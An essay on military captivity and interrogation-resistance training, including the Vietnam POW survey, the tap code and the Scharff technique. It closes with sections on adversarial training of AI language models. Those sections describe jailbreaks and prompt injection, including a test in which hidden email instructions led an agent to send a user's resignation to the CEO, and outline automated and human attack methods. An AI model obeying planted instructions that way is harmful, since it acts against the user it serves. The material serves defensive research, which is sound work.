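The best published figures come from a questionnaire that 39 former prisoners, then studying at the Air War College in Alabama, sent to all the returned prisoners in the winter of 1973–74. Lamar and colleagues, who helped write the questions, reported many of the results. The 308 people who replied were just over half of the 566 service members released in 1973. They came from the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and almost all were aircrew.

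The survey was anonymous, which should have encouraged honesty. But it went out under the name of John Flynn, who had commanded the prisoners in Hanoi, and the men who replied were telling former comrades how well they had resisted. Those most ashamed of their conduct may not have replied.

Of the 308 men, 305 had attended a survival school, leaving too few untrained men for a comparison. However, the questionnaire counted any survival school, including a jungle school in the Philippines that concentrated on survival and evasion. An Air Force colonel who had attended only that school said it gave him no resistance training. More than three men must therefore have lacked resistance training, possibly enough to study. Each man stated which schools he had attended and when, but Lamar and colleagues did not report the results by school.

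The figures here come from the report's text because many of its tables are now illegible. Before the regular prison routine began, captors questioned 99 per cent of the men directly, inflicted what the survey called "significant pain" on 73 per cent, and withheld food or water from 59 per cent. The table shows how many men gave way in this first phase.

| What the prisoner gave | Under significant pain | Under threat of severe punishment |
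|---|---:|---:|
| Military information he believed important | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Propaganda statement, tape or broadcast | 26.1% | 10.5% |

Another 21 per cent said they had produced propaganda under threat after an earlier punishment. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added, but threats seem to have worked much better on people who had already been punished. Friendliness, trickery and other non-physical methods generally failed.

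Significant pain was suffered by 73 per cent of the men. Of those, about one in five gave up military information they thought important, and about one in three produced propaganda. These figures are low given the methods. The most common torture was to tie a man's elbows behind his back and tighten the ropes until his elbows touched.

In the survey, 65 per cent of respondents said they had countered their captors' efforts by giving them unimportant information, 25 per cent were unsure and 10 per cent said they had not. This is the survey's most encouraging result for resistance trainers, but it depends on each man's own judgement of what mattered to the enemy. In a paper in Hunter's collection, Charles Hutchins observed that interrogators asked very few technical questions. He thought a major purpose of the early sessions was to teach the prisoner to comply. If so, a man who believed he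 had fooled his interrogator with a trivial answer may have given him the compliance he wanted.

The men were much less positive about sticking to the big four, which 63 per cent rated very ineffective and another 16 per cent fairly ineffective as a way of protecting vital information. The question asked only about the period before significant pain began, so they weren't simply saying that nobody can hold out under torture. Many may have found that repeating four facts brought the torture on sooner. A majority also thought it ineffective to try to make the captors give up by being belligerent.

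None of this shows how untrained men would have done. The closest comparison is with Korea, before the Code of Conduct existed, where about half of the men put under duress over germ warfare signed confessions. In Vietnam, roughly 36 per cent of the tortured men produced propaganda in the first phase. But that figure leaves out everything after the first phase, and it comes from the men's own replies, whereas official investigators counted the Korean confessions. The difference could easily disappear if researchers counted both the same way.

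Comparing early and late prisoners within Vietnam would not help either, because the captors changed their methods. Hutchins described mainly psychological pressure for the first year and a half, then brutal torture until the autumn of 1969, and much better treatment after that. In the last period, 70 per cent of the men surveyed never suffered significant pain. A man shot down in 1972 might seem to have resisted better than one shot down in 1966 simply because nobody tortured him.

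### Two doctrines, one captor

The services disagreed over the big four, and North Vietnam held men trained under both doctrines in the same prisons, which created something close to an experiment.

According to Hutchins, most of the prisoners in the North went into their first interrogation determined to give only their name, rank, service number and date of birth. They believed that saying anything more would violate the Code. When torture forced them to say more, many became severely depressed and felt guilty, each thinking he was the only one who had failed. The captors exploited this by threatening to tell a man's comrades what he had said.

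Lamar and colleagues blamed the strict teaching for much of this suffering. They knew of a prisoner who had tried to kill himself out of guilt and who later died in captivity, though they did not know how. They also argued that the rule could protect fewer secrets than a planned retreat. Prisoners in Hanoi learned to stop resisting before they lost their mental faculties, because a man who held out too long often gave the Vietnamese more than they had first asked for. Biderman had made a similar point about Korea.

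Eight former prisoners at two war colleges told Lamar and colleagues about their training. A Navy captain, William Lawrence, could not recall anyone mentioning the need for a cover story. Another Navy captain summed up the strict line he had learned with "Ugh". The two Air Force colonels who had heard about cover stories were more satisfied, and one, Samuel Johnson, called his training excellent. But a third Air Force colonel, who had learned only the big four, also thought his training adequate. Eight men are too few to establish a pattern, and their satisfaction with their training does not show how well they resisted in captivity.

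Other prisoners might contradict a cover story. Carlyle Harris, an Air Force pilot captured in April 1965, at first gave only the big four, and his captors beat him for it. In JAG Reporter's *Vietnam POW & Tap Code with (Ret.) Colonel Carlyle “Smitty” Harris* (2020), he said that he and his fellow prisoners later agreed on what they would tell interrogators and said nothing more. Sometimes they got an interrogator to guess the answer to his own question, then agreed with him when he guessed wrong. When forced to write propaganda, they filled it with double meanings. Harris believed that the North Vietnamese hardly used these statements because senior officials could see they would backfire.

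We know that Navy and Air Force prisoners behaved differently, but not which group did better. In a July 1973 memo, Vice Admiral D. H. Bagley wrote that their responses had differed enough to justify a separate Navy review. Lamar and colleagues quoted the memo without saying what the differences were. Their survey recorded each man's service, but the published text does not compare the 203 Air Force replies with the 89 from the Navy.

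That comparison would still be worth making if the data survive. It would be imperfect because many Navy pilots had learned both doctrines and the Air Force was officially barred from teaching cover stories after 1964. But the men did similar jobs and had the same captors. Researchers could group the men by which schools they had attended and when, rather than by service alone, and compare only those captured in the same period. The result would show which kind of training worked better, but not whether either was better than none.

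### What the schools left out

Prisoners in Hanoi most valued the ability to communicate secretly, which the schools did not teach. Mock camps prepared trainees to organize and resist as a group, on the assumption that prisoners could talk to one another. North Vietnam put new arrivals in solitary confinement and punished them for communicating. Among 138 Navy aviators, time in solitary averaged 39 weeks. The median was ten weeks, but one man spent five and a half years alone.

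The prisoners got around this with the tap code. It arranges the alphabet in a grid of five rows and five columns, with C also standing for K. To send a letter, a prisoner taps the number of its row, pauses, and taps the number of its column. H, for instance, is two taps and then three. Unlike Morse code, the code needs no long signals, so it works through a wall or a water pipe.

Harris learned the tap code by chance at the Air Force survival school in Nevada. An instructor, Claude Watkins, mentioned that American prisoners in Germany had tapped messages on a pipe during the Second World War. Harris assumed they had used Morse code, and after class he asked how they had sent the dashes. Watkins drew the grid for him on the blackboard. Arcuri says that Harris borrowed the code from the Boy Scouts, but Harris's account is more detailed and more likely to be right.

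In June 1965, according to PBS, Harris shared a cell with three other Americans who expected to be separated again. He taught them the code, and they used it when they returned to solitary about ten days later. It then spread from cell to cell. New prisoners often had to work out what the tapping meant, and one heard it for months before he understood it.

The code helped prisoners resist. When interrogators told a man that his friends had already talked, so he might as well do the same, he could use the code to ask them. Prisoners could also warn one another about the questions and agree on consistent answers, and the senior officer could set a common policy of giving nothing of value until torture threatened a man's sanity. Harris remembered that the code also created pressure to resist, because when someone came back and described what he had endured, the others resolved to endure at least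 as much.

It also relieved guilt. A prisoner who had broken could learn that everyone else had too, and that the others expected him to recover and resist again. Hutchins reported that most prisoners considered these first messages the greatest boost to morale of their imprisonment. Another paper in the same collection describes a study of how the Navy men coped with solitary confinement. The study found that communication was the most useful activity.

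The network also gave the captors something new to interrogate people about. Of the men captured before the autumn of 1969, 81 per cent said the captors' priorities had included information about the prisoners' organization or communications. Guards sometimes tortured suspected leaders to expose the network, and one senior officer declined command for a time because he knew military secrets and feared being caught up in such a purge. More than a third of the men surveyed also thought that others often misunderstood their tapped messages.

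The schools were slow to learn from the prisoners' experience. Prisoners whom North Vietnam released early reported the code during the war, but Robinson Risner, one of the senior officers in Hanoi, complained that newly captured men still arrived without knowing it. The Air Force's training command asked headquarters to review the policy on prisoners' conduct, but headquarters replied that changes before the fighting ended would be unjustifiable.

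Harris learned the tap code from an instructor at a survival school, though it was not part of the lesson, so the code only partly supports Arcuri's view that ingenuity mattered more than training. The schools also taught trainees to find the senior officer and join his organization. The Air Force course spent two classroom hours on this, and Hank Fowler, a former prisoner, recalled learning there that it was one of his first tasks after capture.

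Instructors could have taught both lessons in an afternoon without frightening anyone, so the lessons are a good argument for preparing people for captivity but a weak one for mock interrogation. When Arcuri asked Fowler what single thing he would add to the course, Fowler chose the tap code.

### Flynn and the kind of men who were captured

John Flynn, the most senior officer in the prisoners' organization, had apparently never attended survival school, though Arcuri mentions this only in passing and gives no source. In late 1970 the North Vietnamese moved most of the prisoners into one camp, and Flynn took command of what the prisoners called the 4th Allied POW Wing, which had squadrons, a staff and a reserve headquarters. He sent about 80 messages a week, which the men memorized because they had no paper. In the survey, 86 per cent of prisoners judged the wing effective.

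Flynn's success shows that a person can lead well in captivity without the course, but not that the course was useless to others. He was an experienced senior officer, and nearly all the men he led had been trained and had spent years developing their own rules and methods. He also took command of the wing after most of the torture had stopped. The experience of an untrained lieutenant held alone in a cell in 1966 would be a better test of whether the course helped.

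The men captured in North Vietnam also had advantages over those captured in Korea that had nothing to do with survival school. Most of the prisoners in Korea were enlisted men, many with little schooling, while 98 per cent of those in North Vietnam were Navy and Air Force officers. These officers had volunteered for a dangerous job and passed years of selection, and most intended to make a career of it. One former prisoner wrote that most of his companions had an IQ of 135 or more, but only about one person in a hundred scores that high, so he was probably expressing admiration rather than reporting test scores.

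The prisoners held in South Vietnam were more like those in Korea. Two-thirds of them were enlisted soldiers and Marines, and they tended to be younger and less educated than the men in Hanoi. About 30 per cent died. Former Army prisoners told the Army chief of staff that some groups had lost their command structure and that, in isolated cases, prisoners had taken food from weaker companions.

The men in the South had poorer training, since the Army taught only the big four and gave ordinary soldiers less practice. But they were also starving in small jungle camps, with malaria, dysentery and hardly any medicine, so training alone may not explain how they behaved. Some of them resisted well. The Army group noted that older black soldiers who had become sergeants found it easier than younger ones to reject propaganda about racism in America, and attributed this to their professional outlook.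 Here again, the effects of training can't be separated from those of age and commitment to the service.

Many former prisoners credited religious faith, character or their companions. Edward Mechenbier, an Air Force pilot, thought his best survival training was his harsh first year at the Air Force Academy, where older cadets bully the new ones. Arcuri concludes from such accounts that character rather than training helped them. But the prisoners could not know how they would have behaved without their training, and they were more likely to remember praying than to notice whether training had made them calmer.

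Those who praised the courses face the same limit. Both sides can explain the good record in Hanoi equally well unless researchers find men who differed in training but were otherwise similar.

### When familiarity helped

One argument that training helps is that most people are unprepared for captivity. Biderman's *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity*, which draws mainly on survivors of captivity in Korea and China, reports that very few former prisoners had seriously considered that they might be captured. A course at least forces people to imagine it and decide in advance what they would do. Biderman called his evidence largely impressionistic and offered hypotheses rather than conclusions. A later U.S. Navy self-study course states more confidently that lessons from Korea show a person can learn skills for facing captivity, but this is a reason for taking the course rather than evidence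 that it works.

Accounts from some prisoners in Hanoi support the idea that mock captivity can make real captivity familiar. John Paul Cerak told an interviewer that he almost laughed aloud because the interrogation room looked so much like the one at survival school. Donald Spoon said he had drawn strength and knowledge from his course, and that he noticed no difference from the mock camp until his first torture session.

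Neither man said that this had made him disclose less. Spoon's comparison also no longer holds at the point where most prisoners began to give way. Another former prisoner, John Fer, thought that his training had taught people to expect isolation, threats and violence without giving them a realistic idea of how to combat them.

Familiarity can also mislead prisoners. Survival school had taught Spike Nasmyth to expect a kind interrogator after a brutal one. When a brutal interrogator beat him, he held on, waiting for the kind one, who "never showed up". He wrote that this expectation was the main thing that kept him going and that it nearly got him killed. Instructors could reduce this risk by teaching several ways an interrogation might develop and warning that the real one may follow none of them.

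Trainees' confidence is also a poor measure of how well they would resist. It probably helps people endure captivity, and it may help them refuse a weak threat. But the small gain in trainees' sense of control that Hutchins and Estey measured in San Diego does not show what those men would have disclosed later. Even a poor course can evidently leave people feeling better prepared. In the Vietnam survey, former prisoners thought the refresher training in their own units had been infrequent, cursory and often irrelevant, yet it had made them slightly more confident.

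Too much confidence in a rigid rule may have done harm in Hanoi. The men who were sure that a good officer could give only his name, rank, service number and date of birth had the most to lose when they found that they could not. A course would do better to make trainees confident that they can recover after giving way, because most of them would need to.

Hutchins also noticed that a confident manner might reveal little about how well a prisoner had resisted. After the prisoners moved into large cells in late 1970, when their treatment was fairly good and they could expect to survive, some became very defiant. He thought some of these men were making up for having resisted less firmly in the early years, and he noted that the senior men did not join in. An observer who visited only in 1971 might have mistaken the most defiant men for the best resisters.

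### Later captures

Since Vietnam, far fewer people have been captured, and they have been held for much shorter periods. Iraq shot down the British airmen John Peters and John Nichol on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War and showed them on television within days. Both later wrote that beatings had forced them to give more than their name, rank, service number and date of birth. Prisoners in Hanoi had also given in to violence despite their preparation, and neither airman could know how much sooner he would have given in without preparation.

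Iran used less force against the 15 British sailors and marines it seized in March 2007. It held them for 13 days, and several said on camera that they had entered Iranian waters, which the British government denied. After their release they described being blindfolded, isolated and threatened with seven years in prison if they did not confess. In January 2016 Iran held ten American sailors for about 15 hours after their two boats strayed into its waters, and one of the sailors, an officer, apologized on video. A US Navy investigation criticized the crews' preparation and found that some crew members had fallen short of the Code of Conduct.

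In Vietnam, by contrast, only about one in ten of the men in the survey made propaganda in the first phase under threat alone. The aviators' training may not explain the difference, because the circumstances also differed. The aviators were at war, and a propaganda statement could help to prolong the fighting. The crews held by Iran were detained in peacetime, and might have seen admitting a navigational error as a minor concession to get everyone home. American guidance on peacetime detention is also less strict than the wartime rules. The Iranian cases are better evidence that crews need to know which rules apply to them than that a mock interrogation would have kept them silent.

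The war in Ukraine has produced thousands of prisoners. United Nations human rights monitors found that the great majority of the released Ukrainian prisoners they interviewed had been tortured or otherwise ill-treated. There are now probably enough prisoners from this war to compare those who had resistance training with those who did not, but no such comparison seems to be public.

To compare trained and untrained prisoners, a service would need a record of each person's training before capture and would have to ask everyone the same questions on return. It could compare people held in the same prison in the same months, so that they had faced similar treatment. Prisoners held together could report on one another's conduct as well as their own. The service could also count who appears in captors' propaganda videos, which would not depend on anyone's memory. However, captors choose whom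 to film, so a prisoner's absence from the videos would not prove that he or she had refused. Since special forces would be heavily represented among the trained, the fairest comparison would be within a single kind of unit, between people who had taken the practical course before capture and those still waiting for a place.

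## Whether practice against one kind of pressure protects against another

A captivity course has to prepare soldiers for captors its instructors may not have anticipated. Psychologists say a trained skill transfers when people can use it in a different situation. Most experiments on stress training tested people on the same skill they had practiced, under much the same pressure, so they are good evidence that practice helps but poor evidence that the skill transfers.

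### Two theories of transfer

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that training helps with a new task only to the extent that it shares elements with the practised one. They had found that people who practised judging the areas of rectangles improved much less at judging other shapes. If they were right, a mock interrogation should copy the real one as closely as possible, down to the hood and the questions, as in the military slogan "train how you fight". In *Stress Training Efficacy in an Aviation Context*, McClernon (2009) also argues for practising under stress, on the grounds that memory works better when people are in the same emotional state as when they learned.

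The other theory is that people learn something more general, such as how to keep their mind on a task while their heart is pounding, or confidence that they can cope. *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* (Driskell, Johnston and Salas, 2001) distinguishes the surface features of training, such as its setting and examples, from the principles it teaches. If the principles still apply, the training should transfer even when the surface features change.

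The theories are hard to separate, because someone who credits shared elements can count a shared principle as an element and so explain almost any success. Researchers also disagree about what makes a situation new. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) point out that "context" means the physical surroundings in some studies, such as being on land or under water, while in others it means how similar the mental operations are. If a polite officer takes over from a shouting one in the same cell, the prisoner's surroundings are identical but the task is quite different.

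### Changing the stressor or the task

Driskell, Johnston and Salas ran two experiments with computer-based tasks to test whether brief training for one stressor helps people cope with another. Driskell and Johnston describe both in *Stress Exposure Training*. In the first, participants did a task either under time pressure or amid noise, trained for that stressor, and did the task again under it. Then those who had trained for noise worked under time pressure, and the others worked amid noise.

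The second experiment changed the task instead. Everyone worked under stress, but people who had trained on task A switched to task B at the end, and vice versa. In both experiments, participants reported less stress and performed better after training, and they kept these benefits when the stressor or the task was new.

This suggests that captivity training instructors need not predict every pressure a prisoner will face. But Driskell and Johnston mention no untrained comparison group. By the final trial of the first experiment, participants had done the task several times, so ordinary practice could explain some of their success under the new stressor. Practice explains the second experiment's results less easily, because the final task was new. Neither experiment changed the stressor and the task together, as capture by an unfamiliar enemy would.

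Noise and deadlines are also very different from captivity. Captors do use loud noise, but the participants knew that the noise they heard would soon stop and would not harm them. An interrogator, unlike noise, tries something else when one method fails. The participants also only had to do a task well, while a prisoner has to weigh keeping secrets against his own safety and that of his comrades.

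A flying experiment came closer to real danger. In *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) recruited 30 people who had never flown and taught them to fly a simulator by its instruments. Half of them, chosen at random, then put a foot in ice water for five minutes while an experimenter advised them to breathe normally, concentrate on the task and pay close attention to the heading and other targets. They flew the simulator for another ten minutes with a foot in the water. The other half practised for just as long without the ice water.

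After a short break, everyone flew a real light aircraft for 15 minutes with an instructor beside them. The ice-water group flew more smoothly, and the instructors, who did not know who was in which group, rated its members higher. On both measures, the training accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people.

The trained group still found the flight as stressful as the others did. In McClernon's earlier study of 20 beginners, ice water was the stressor in both the training and the test, and the trained group reported less stress and flew better. These two small studies suggest that familiarity with a stressor calms people mainly when they meet the same one again, but that a way of working under stress can carry over to a new one. If so, a course might help a prisoner even if it doesn't make capture less frightening.

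The flight came minutes after the training, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts. The trained group received both the advice and the ice water, so the advice alone might have produced the benefit.

### When to introduce the stress

Transfer to a stressful situation also depends on when stress begins during training. The Israeli psychologists Nehemia Friedland and Giora Keinan compared five ways of preparing people to detect targets under stress, all with the same total training time. According to the summary in *Stress Effects on Transfer from Virtual Environment Flight Training* (McClernon, 2009), people who learned the task only in calm conditions did worst in the final test. Those who practised under stress from the start also did fairly badly.

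The best results came from learning the task calmly and then practising it under stress, with or without a period in between for getting used to the stress by itself. Learning the task and then experiencing the stress, without ever combining the two, was less effective.

Full stress at the start of training probably does harm because beginners have to learn the task and cope with their fear at the same time. In an experiment with 180 men, separating task learning from exposure to stress worked better when trainees could avoid the stress by performing well, but made no difference when the stress came however well they did.

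In a mock interrogation, good answers usually bring some relief, so trainees should probably master them in the classroom first. Robson and Manacapilli gave the US Air Force similar advice about training under stress in general. The Swedish trainees who froze in front of their interrogators, a week after learning how to answer them, may have needed more practice in calm conditions. Mock detentions held before any lessons reverse the recommended order, but they can still show trainees what they need to learn, as long as the detentions are mild and instructors do not count them as practice.

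Friedland and Keinan also experimented with electric shocks. Shocks that grew gradually stronger prepared trainees better than constant ones, but only if the trainees knew how strong the shocks would get. Those who did not know became helpless. When the later task was not stressful, stress training was no better than calm training, and sometimes worse.

Some people also benefit more from stressful practice than others. In another of their studies, 297 infantrymen moved at a crouch along a trench while shooting at targets. Half of them trained believing that live rounds were passing overhead, with plenty of medical supplies on hand, and everyone took the final test under those conditions. The stressful training most helped soldiers whose questionnaire answers had shown confidence that they would not get hurt in dangerous situations, so less confident trainees may need to start with less stressful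 practice.

There is some evidence that stress makes learning less flexible. In a laboratory experiment on memory, volunteers who had just been through a stressful procedure learned as well as others but were worse at generalizing from what they had learned, and this difficulty was linked to how much their cortisol had risen. If the same is true of captivity courses, the most frightening exercises could teach lessons that trainees are least able to apply to other situations.

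### The friendly interrogator

Captivity courses mainly train people to withstand hostile treatment, but one of the most admired interrogators of the Second World War was friendly. From 1943, Hanns Scharff questioned captured American fighter pilots at a Luftwaffe centre near Frankfurt. He spoke fluent English and did not use physical force.

Scharff's approach began with fear. A new prisoner, isolated and disoriented, would learn that the Gestapo might treat him as a spy unless he proved he was a genuine airman, for instance by naming his unit and base. Scharff presented himself as wanting to save him from this. Once the prisoner had relaxed, Scharff became a friend, sharing jokes and home-made food. He also took prisoners who had promised not to escape for walks in the woods, where he avoided obvious military questions and let them talk.

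The Germans kept detailed files on Allied pilots and units, and Scharff used these to seem to know everything already. He would ask a question and then answer it himself. After several of these, he would reach something he did not know, and the prisoner often told him, assuming it was in the files too. Scharff never revealed that the answer was new to him, so he could use the same trick again.

Scharff's kindness worked partly because prisoners had feared something worse. It is unclear how often he succeeded, because much of the story comes from his own recollections, although Raymond Toliver, who turned them into a book, checked them with former prisoners. Francis Gabreski, the leading American ace in Europe, was reportedly one of the few who gave him nothing. The American military was impressed enough to have Scharff lecture at the Pentagon after the war, and it later taught some of his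 methods to its own interrogators.

### Experiments and field studies

Pär Anders Granhag, a psychologist at the University of Gothenburg, and his colleagues have turned Scharff's approach into a set of tactics they can test. In a typical experiment, volunteers play informants who know some details of a planned terrorist attack and have reasons both to help the police and to hold something back. Some meet a friendly interviewer who describes what he already knows and makes claims for them to confirm or deny. Others are asked direct questions.

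Across these experiments, the Scharff technique has tended to draw out more new information. It also leads people to overestimate what the interviewer knew and underestimate how much they have told him.

The volunteers have typically been students and other civilians, not people trained to resist interrogation. They also had instructions to reveal something, while a prisoner usually wants to reveal as little as possible. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the technique works on untrained and partly willing sources, but they do not show how well it would work on a graduate of a captivity course.

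People underestimate how much they have revealed, and this is the most worrying result for captivity training because a prisoner can't stop giving away information if he hasn't noticed he is doing it. The result also casts some doubt on the survey of former prisoners from Vietnam, who reported that friendliness and trickery had generally failed. They may have been right, but a man tricked by a friendly interrogator might well have given the same answer.

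Rapport may also work on people who are determined to resist. Laurence Alison, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues analysed 181 British police interrogations of terrorism suspects. Suspects were less likely to stay silent, claim not to remember, talk about something irrelevant or use other counter-interrogation tactics when interviewers treated them with respect and adapted to what they said. However, it is easier to be respectful towards someone who is already talking, so the suspects' cooperation may partly explain the interviewers' behaviour. The suspects also had lawyers and no reason to expect a beating, so the finding may not apply to military captives.

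Some of the suspects may have had resistance training, since both the IRA and al-Qaeda gave members written advice on interrogation, but the results do not separate trained suspects from untrained ones. In *Exploring Resistance Training with Terrorists*, Kane reports that many captured terrorists claim to have had such training, while American officials believe that it was slight and had lost its value by the time of capture. Kane still finds senior terrorists unusually hard to interrogate, but attributes this to their ideology. Kane thinks training can strengthen resistance that comes from conviction but cannot create it.

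Kane does not compare trained and untrained detainees, and exaggerates in claiming that rapport alone has never persuaded an important detainee to cooperate. In 2002 Abu Zubaydah, a detainee with close links to al-Qaeda, told FBI agents who had built rapport with him that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had planned the September 11 attacks. He was in hospital with gunshot wounds at the time, so his case does not show the effect of rapport alone either.

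### Preparing people for kindness

If transfer depends on shared elements, practice with a shouting interrogator will do little to prepare a prisoner for a friendly one like Scharff. The general theory gives more reason for hope, because a trainee who has learned to decide in advance what to protect can do so with any interrogator. But he has to realize that he is being interrogated, and he may not feel the fear that reminded him of this in training. Friedland and Keinan found that stress training brought no advantage on an unstressful task, which suggests that harsher exercises would not solve this problem.

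Some American exercises have given trainees practice against friendly questioning, including the "soft sell" at the Navy school in San Diego and the first full interrogation in the PREAL exercise. PREAL trainees could also learn how much a harmless-looking answer can reveal, which Scharff's prisoners needed to know.

Scharff's success is also relevant to the old dispute over whether prisoners should give only the big four (name, rank, service number and date of birth). Prisoners who fall back on harmless conversation may hold out better under torture than those who stick to these facts. But harmless conversation is what Scharff wanted from prisoners, and a friendly interrogator has very little to work with if he gets only the big four.

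Courses could reduce this risk by teaching that confirming, denying or correcting an interrogator's statement counts as disclosure, however much he seems to know. Carlyle Harris and his fellow prisoners in Hanoi sometimes agreed with an interrogator's wrong guesses. This would have been dangerous with Scharff, who asked questions he already knew the answers to and could have caught them lying.

This kind of practice doesn't require cold, hunger or fear. An instructor could record a chat with each trainee over a meal, then ask him to list what he had given away. Playing back the recording would show the trainee anything he had missed, and might be more persuasive than a lecture on Scharff.

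### One captor or any captor

Armed forces have tended to base captivity training on their most recent enemy. After the Korean War, British courses imitated communist captors, while American courses did not teach the tap code that prisoners in Hanoi would later need.

In *Return with Honor*, US Air Force major Ryan (2004) feared a similar mismatch in the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She wrote that American forces were preparing to fight any adversary anywhere, but that their captivity training was too inflexible to help them adjust to an unfamiliar captor. They might become prisoners of war, detainees or hostages, and international law gave them little clear protection in some of these situations. She proposed a core curriculum of adaptable skills that would help captives "regardless of the captor or location of captivity".

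Ryan based her case on a review of law and existing training, and on questionnaires for American and foreign military students in California. This evidence can reveal gaps in the courses, but not whether a core curriculum would prepare people better. The experiments by Driskell and colleagues give the idea some support, since stress training remained useful when the stressor or the task changed. But Driskell and Johnston argue that the content of stress training has to fit its setting. A ship's combat crew and an ambulance crew can go through the same three phases, but need to practise different skills under different kinds of stress.

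They also warn that people who have drilled a single response may keep using it after it stops being correct. A core curriculum should therefore not consist mainly of fixed answers, as the experience with the big four in Hanoi also suggests.

General advice can also be too vague to use, because the best thing to say depends on the captor. "Assess your captor and adapt" is sensible, but a frightened prisoner would still not know what to say next. Talking about family may make a hostage-taker less likely to harm him, but it could help an interrogator like Scharff.

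Specific information seems to help people under stress. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which some participants learned beforehand how a stressful task would feel, what would happen and what they could do about it. These participants were less anxious and made fewer errors under stress than people who received only general instructions. Such a classroom lesson could describe several captors in the time it takes to run one mock interrogation.

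The core of training might be a few concrete actions that are useful in almost any captivity, such as controlling one's breathing, deciding which facts to protect, trying to contact other prisoners and recovering after giving way. Trainees would then learn to work out what the captor wants, because an interrogator seeking military secrets, a government seeking a televised confession and a kidnapper seeking a ransom call for different responses.

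Trainees could practise the same core actions with two or three contrasting types of captor, at least one of them friendly. If transfer depends on principles, the contrast should help trainees recognize those principles in a new setting. But practical courses are short, and each extra type leaves less time to practise with the others, so schools would still have to judge which types their trainees are most likely to meet.

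## How AI systems are trained against simulated attacks

AI developers also use simulated attacks to train their systems to resist real ones, a method called adversarial training. They have a great advantage over survival schools because they can attack the same system thousands of times, keep a copy without this training for comparison, and test both with attacks that were not used in training.

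Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions that override the ones the model should follow. An injection is indirect if the attacker hides the instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else.

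OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests of an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. A simulated attacker sent the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

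### The training loop

Suppose a company wants its email assistant to ignore planted instructions. It generates a few thousand emails that contain them and has the assistant process each one. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the assistant followed the planted instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did.

The company then trains the assistant on the attacks that succeeded. For each attack, it supplies or rewards the response the assistant should have given. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that response more likely. The old attacks now mostly fail, so the company searches for new ones that work on the updated assistant and trains it again.

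A model should usually refuse a jailbreak, but when it encounters an indirect injection, it should ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini model to do this, using an automated attacker to generate injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios. It reported that this training significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on Gemini's performance on ordinary tasks.

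### The min-max formula

Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image it had previously got right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim of the training in a formula that is easiest to read in two steps:

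$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W(\theta, x, y)$$

- $x$ is an image, written as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels, and $y$ is its correct label, such as "cat".
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images that the classifier will meet, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them.
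- $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters.
- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds to the image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is.
- $W$ is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause on one image.

The first line describes the attacker's search for the allowed change that maximizes the loss. In the second line, the developer chooses parameters to minimize the average of these worst losses. If the result is close to zero, hardly any allowed change can fool the classifier, but changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might.

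Nobody can try every allowed change, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst one. Their attack calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's loss, changes each one slightly, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. For small colour photographs, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack took seven steps. They then trained the classifier on the changed photographs with their original labels.

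In tests on handwritten digits, a simple one-step attack cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 99.2 per cent to 6.4 per cent. A classifier trained against simulated attacks scored 98.8 per cent on unaltered digits and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack the researchers tried. The training worked less well on photographs, where accuracy under the strongest attack was only 45.8 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was also lower, at 87.3 per cent compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training.

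Classifiers trained against a weak attack, which made large changes to images in one step, learned to handle it but had no resistance to the stronger multi-step attack. The digit classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger than those used in training. Some small classifiers trained against the multi-step attack ended up giving every image the same label, so they were very hard to fool but useless for telling images apart.

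### When the attack is text

Text has no good equivalent of $\mathcal{S}$, the set of small changes an attacker may make to an image. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel changes slightly, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attacker can also write at any length, in any language and over many messages. A low attack success rate therefore shows only that the developer's search found few attacks that work.

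The search is also harder for text than for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but there is nothing halfway between two words. One well-known method calculates a string of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for the attacker to add to a request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries for one string.

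Nasr and colleagues consider such calculations unreliable for text and generally prefer attackers that write and revise ordinary language. The attacker proposes several versions of an attack, scores the model's responses, and uses the most promising versions to write more.

Long answers are also harder to score than image labels, which are either right or wrong, because a judge has to decide whether an answer would help someone do harm. Automated judges make mistakes and attackers can exploit them, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking changed with the measure of success.

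### Where the attacks come from

The oldest source of simulated attacks is human red-teaming, in which people play the attacker. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the humans because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people. But it shows that automated attackers were missing attacks that people could find, and Google still uses human red teams to look for new prompt injections against its office software.

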